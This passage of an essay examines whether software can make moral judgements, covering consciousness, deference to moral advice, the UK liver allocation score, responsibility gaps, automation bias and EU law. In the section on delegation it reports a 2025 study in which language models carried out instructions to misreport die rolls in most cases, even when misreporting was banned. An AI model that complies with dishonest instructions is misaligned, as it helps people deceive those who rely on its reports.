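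Guilt raises the same issue. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. Suppose a robot responds by finding the judgement that caused the harm and revising it. A functionalist might call this guilt if the robot's state played enough of guilt's usual role. Sparrow would not, because guilt can blight a person's life and forgiveness can transform it. He thinks no output could show that a machine really felt remorse, and that people could see remorse only in a being with an expressive face and body who shared their daily lives.

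In 2026 researchers still have no agreed test for consciousness in AI, partly because they disagree about what consciousness is. According to global workspace theory, it arises when information becomes available to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could in principle be built to do this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical structure, and implies that an ordinary computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. Véliz suspects that a living body may be necessary. A language model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence either way, because it has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings, and developers can train it to claim or deny that it has feelings.

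Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms can feel. It is a reasonable working assumption that a transplant formula feels nothing. For language models, the same assumption is plausible but unproven, and critics who rely on it should say how confident they are.

### What a moral thermometer would need

Even if software cannot make moral judgements, it might still help. A thermometer measures heat without feeling any, and people rely on it because they have checked it against agreed facts, such as the melting point of ice. Sparrow denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, so he would say that there are no comparable facts to check moral advice against.

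Easy cases could provide a partial test of a program's moral judgement. Nearly everyone agrees that a kidney should not go to a patient whose body will certainly reject it, and a program that recommends such a transplant is faulty. But a program could pass every easy test and still go wrong on the hard cases, which are the ones where people want advice.

Early thermometers had a similar problem. An alcohol thermometer and a mercury one could agree at two fixed points but differ by several degrees in between, and scientists had no other way to find the true temperature. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, and distrusted the types that did not. Researchers similarly reword a moral question to see whether a model's answer changes. This kind of check exposes unreliable instruments, but a consistently prejudiced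 program would pass it.

Comparing a program's moral advice with a surgeon's judgements or patients' survival is only a partial test, since a program that predicts these accurately may still favour the wrong patient. But people can use some advice without knowing how reliable the adviser is. Suppose a program reports that a kidney patient missed her appointments because she had no transport. The committee can check this and decide whether it matters, much as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof. The program doesn't need feeling or understanding for this, because the committee members have both. This safeguard fails when they have no time to check, and it is weaker if the program selects its reasons badly, since a one-sided list of true facts can mislead.

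### A dilemma about more capable machines

Jenkins and Purves argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016) that answering the objection by building machines with the missing properties creates a new problem. If a machine is not conscious, it may lack capacities, such as empathy, that people depend on in moral decisions. If it is conscious, this is less of a worry, but the machine may have moral standing, and people would then have to ask whether it is permissible to create it to serve them. Jenkins and Purves think it will be seriously difficult in either case to program machines to make moral decisions reliably.

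If a hospital's software adviser suffered whenever a patient died on the waiting list, the hospital could no longer copy it, retrain it or switch it off as it pleased. Véliz says that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to do these things because algorithms do not care about their own existence, but this one might. A cautious hospital would also have a problem if it could not tell whether the adviser was suffering.

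Semler's argument could avoid this problem, because a machine that understood and responded to moral reasons without consciousness might be a moral agent that nobody could wrong. This depends on her speculative claim that such a machine is possible, and on the view that only conscious beings can be wronged. Decision support avoids the problem more easily, because a program that helps a committee doesn't need every capacity the committee has. It only has to do its own part of the work reliably enough.

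### What each argument would exclude

The table assumes that each argument succeeds and that the software is not conscious.

| Argument | Calculating consequences | Advising a person | Deciding without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Véliz: valuing requires feeling | allowed | allowed as a tool | allowed only if people remain responsible |
| Sparrow: authority requires a life | allowed | allowed, with no more authority than a book | may be wrong when the stakes are high |
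| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser: right reasons | allowed | allowed if the person can judge the reasons | wrong in matters of life and death unless the results are much better |

If the software were conscious, the dilemma could count against all three uses, including calculation, because the objection would then be about how people treat the machine. This is a good reason not to build conscious software for work a formula can do.

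Semler argues that someone who opposes robot judges must explain why sentencing in particular needs a conscious judge, not just point out that robots aren't conscious. One possible reason is that a prisoner who asks for mercy may want it from someone who knows what it is like to dread losing years of freedom, and a program would not give him that even if its sentence were right. A patient waiting for a lung transplant has less reason to mind that the formula used to rank patients feels nothing, provided the ranking is fair and a person can correct it.

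## Who may decide and who answers for the result

A public body could be wrong to rely on a program's moral verdicts even if they were correct. Its officials might not be entitled to act on a verdict they can't explain, and the people affected might have had no say in how the program works. Every real program also makes mistakes, and somebody has to answer for them.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

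People accept facts from others all the time. It isn't odd for a passenger to believe the pilot's estimate of the arrival time, even if she could never work it out herself. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. Philosophers call this difference the problem of moral testimony, or moral deference.

In 2014 the philosopher Robert Howell imagined "Google Morals", a service that gives the correct answer to any moral question. Many people feel that something is wrong with a person who runs her life by it, even though its answers are always right. Howell thinks this is because she may lack the feelings and habits that normally go with moral beliefs and are part of being a good person. Alison Hills had argued in 2009 that such a person lacks understanding. Someone in this position knows that an act is wrong but can't say why, so she can't judge a similar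 case without asking again, and she doesn't act for the reasons that make her action right.

Other philosophers see little wrong with deference. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often ask for moral advice and are right to, for example when they know they are too angry to judge a quarrel fairly. She thinks examples like the one about meat seem odd because the question is controversial and nobody can tell who the experts are. David Enoch argued in 2014 that a person who refuses to defer to a more reliable adviser exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged, and does so for the sake of her own understanding.

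Enoch's argument seems especially strong for a public body such as a transplant service, because patients bear the risk of a bad allocation and the service doesn't exist to improve its officials' characters. But the argument holds only if the official knows the adviser is more reliable, which Sparrow thinks nobody can establish for moral advice. Hills's worry also applies in another form, because an official owes a rejected patient a reason, and the program's recommendation is a weak one.

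Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that officials can supply such a reason without knowing how the program works. They distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the act. Even if an appeal court suspects that a trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, it considers only whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound and doesn't investigate her motives. A hospital could likewise ask whether the way a program distributes organs has a good ethical justification. If it does, and the program is reliable, Babic and colleagues think people can trust it, much as they trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

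They have little faith in tools that claim to explain an opaque program's decisions afterwards. Such a tool fits a simple formula to one decision, such as a refused loan, but that formula may not fit the next applicant.

One of their examples raises a difficulty for the proposal. They imagine a transparent program that allocates organs by sensible criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a program perfectly and still not trust it. But if the program were opaque, a committee could find a respectable justification for every transplant the program recommended and never learn about the cars. To discover the rule, the committee would have to compare many similar patients and think to check what they drove.

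### Consent to being ruled by software

The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 of "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it to some degree.
2. Reliance on algorithms tends to limit participation and understanding.
3. Therefore it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions are good.

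Danaher builds on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Danaher thinks software could be worse than human experts in this respect, because citizens can at least question experts and expect an answer in terms they share.

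Someone who judges procedures only by their results will reject premise 1. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the system. Anyone who dislikes the points the US lung score gives to children can object to the exact number, whereas a committee that deliberates in private may not know its own trade-offs, let alone publish them. So published weights can be easier to contest than the private reasoning they replace. Danaher worries mainly about systems so complicated that publishing them would help few people.

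Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, bases the legitimacy of hospital software on participation. Like Talat and colleagues, he doesn't think a description of how people judge can replace discussion among them. Following the philosopher Adela Cortina, he also sharply distinguishes decision support from automated decisions. If legitimacy depends on participation, the people a formula affects must be able to argue about it and get an answer, so publishing it isn't enough.

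### Younger patients and the UK liver score

The United Kingdom's scoring system for donor livers is complicated enough to test both sides of this dispute. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as placing each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. For most adults, the order of offers depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer the patient would survive over the next five years with the liver than without it. According to agediscrimination.info, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

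*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults on the non-urgent list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, including the pandemic.

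The scheme also shifted transplants from younger patients to older ones. Death rates became more even across age groups, which counts in its favour. But researchers reported in The Lancet Healthy Longevity in 2024 that the score predicts more benefit as patients get older. Some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have outscored many younger patients with severe disease.

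The five-year limit helps explain the complaint. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one.

| | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 2 years | 32 years |
| 65-year-old | 4 years | 11 years |

A score that counts survival only up to five years ranks the older patient first, but counting whole lifetimes would reverse the order. As with lungs, better predictions of survival would not settle which period should count.

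In April 2025 seven patient organisations challenged the score in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC (primary sclerosing cholangitis) is a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. The organisations accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. They said its designers had used a five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data, and that more data had since become available. They asked NHSBT to have the calculation peer reviewed, present it transparently, reconsider how it treats age, and take account of patients' quality of life while they wait. Patients described waiting for years while too ill to work.

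NHSBT was already reviewing the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft review in September 2025, describes recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, create an appeals process and give people a tool for calculating scores. The charity also complained that NHSBT had failed for more than five years to make some agreed changes. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. Rowe was one of the researchers behind the 2024 study of age.

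This history only partly supports the reply to Danaher. Because the score was explicit, researchers could show how age affected it, which would have been much harder with surgeons' unrecorded judgements. But patients said the weights were unclear, and a patient who didn't know her score could hardly contest it. Patients could take part in the review, but the final decision belonged to NHSBT's senior managers, as the British Liver Trust explained. Publishing a formula allows people to find its faults, but someone must also have the duty and the means to fix them.

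### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when software causes harm for which somebody ought to be responsible, but nobody controlled the software or could foresee the harm well enough to deserve the blame. He was thinking of machines that learn, because their makers can't fully predict what they will do after training and their users can't fully control them.

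The liver scheme is a simpler case. In September 2019, when NHSBT updated its rules for kidneys and pancreases, an unexpected and untested change was also made to the liver scheme. For eight days it affected how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers. Suppose a patient missed a liver as a result. The programmer may have made an honest mistake, and the surgeon could not have seen it. But NHSBT ran the scheme and should have tested the change, so it would clearly be responsible for explaining what happened and putting it right.

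Blaming someone, requiring an explanation from them and giving them the job of preventing harm are different things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that software can therefore open several responsibility gaps. Different parties can fill them. A developer can answer for testing the program and disclosing its limits. The public body can answer for choosing the program and its weights. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) states that an advisory group that writes policy on the organisation's behalf produced the liver scheme's weights. An official can answer for an individual case if she has the time, information and authority to change the result. The state can compensate a victim even if nobody was at fault.

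Responsibility is harder to assign if an agency buys a language model from a company. The company may not know how the agency will use the model, and the agency can't inspect how the company trained it. They could agree in advance who will answer for what, but the public would need to be able to see the agreement.

Danaher suggested in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility might be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare people guilt they don't deserve. Some patients in the US lung exercise felt they were playing God and might have been glad of this. But a patient who is refused an organ may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision, and an institution could easily describe a careless choice as a tragic one.

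The Catholic Church's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent who can accept the consequences of a decision, and that people must remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", addresses the subject with the higher authority of a papal encyclical. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, which suggests that he sees AI as a social question comparable to industrial labour.

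A public body can't blame its software if only people can be responsible. But that doesn't settle which person should answer for the result, so Matthias's problem would remain even if he accepted that machines are never responsible.

### Leaving the last word to a person

The usual remedy is to have a person make the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that this person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. The remedy works only if the person notices when the software is wrong and is willing to overrule it.

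Experiments give reason to doubt that people will catch software's mistakes. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

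Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice from software. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

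Moral advice also influences people, even if they know it comes from software. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had produced advice both for and against the sacrifice. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice they read, whether or not they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Myers and Everett found that people say they trust moral advice less if it comes from an AI, but this distrust may not protect them from its influence.

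But in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily if it matched a stereotype about the person they were judging. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this tendency. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert. Officials may therefore be a better check on software than the flight simulator results suggest, at least soon after such a failure.

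### How delegation affects honesty

Software can also change what people are willing to ask for. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies of this effect with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number, which gave them a reason to lie. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

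| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A machine following rules the participant wrote | about 75% |
| A machine trained on data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could get the result they wanted without stating it explicitly. This was true whether they had to delegate or chose to.

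The researchers also compared language models with human agents who received written instructions. When told to be completely dishonest, people complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, while the models complied in 58 to 98 percent. Explicitly banning misreporting in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Developers have since replaced these models, so current rates may differ.

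The participants stood to gain small sums of money themselves, while an official who sets policy usually has no such personal gain. The pattern is still worrying for public bodies. The head of a welfare office who would never write "refuse claimants who are too ill to appeal" might ask software to cut spending and get much the same result. Published weights make this harder because, like the rules in the experiment, they require someone to write down the trade-off.

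### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health.

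Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, may apply even when a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A hospital therefore couldn't be sure of avoiding Article 22 just by having a doctor sign off every ranking.

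Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

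The Act may not cover some moral decision software, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed formula with published weights might not count as AI, even if it determines who gets an organ. Neither article governs the UK's liver score, because the UK has left the EU and has its own data protection law.

A legal right to overrule a program doesn't ensure that people will use that right well. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He recommends that an agency first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that its proposed oversight works. A transplant service could do this by putting wrong rankings into practice cases and counting how many its staff catch. Article 14 doesn't spell out such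 a test, but without one a service has little idea whether its staff would catch the program's errors.
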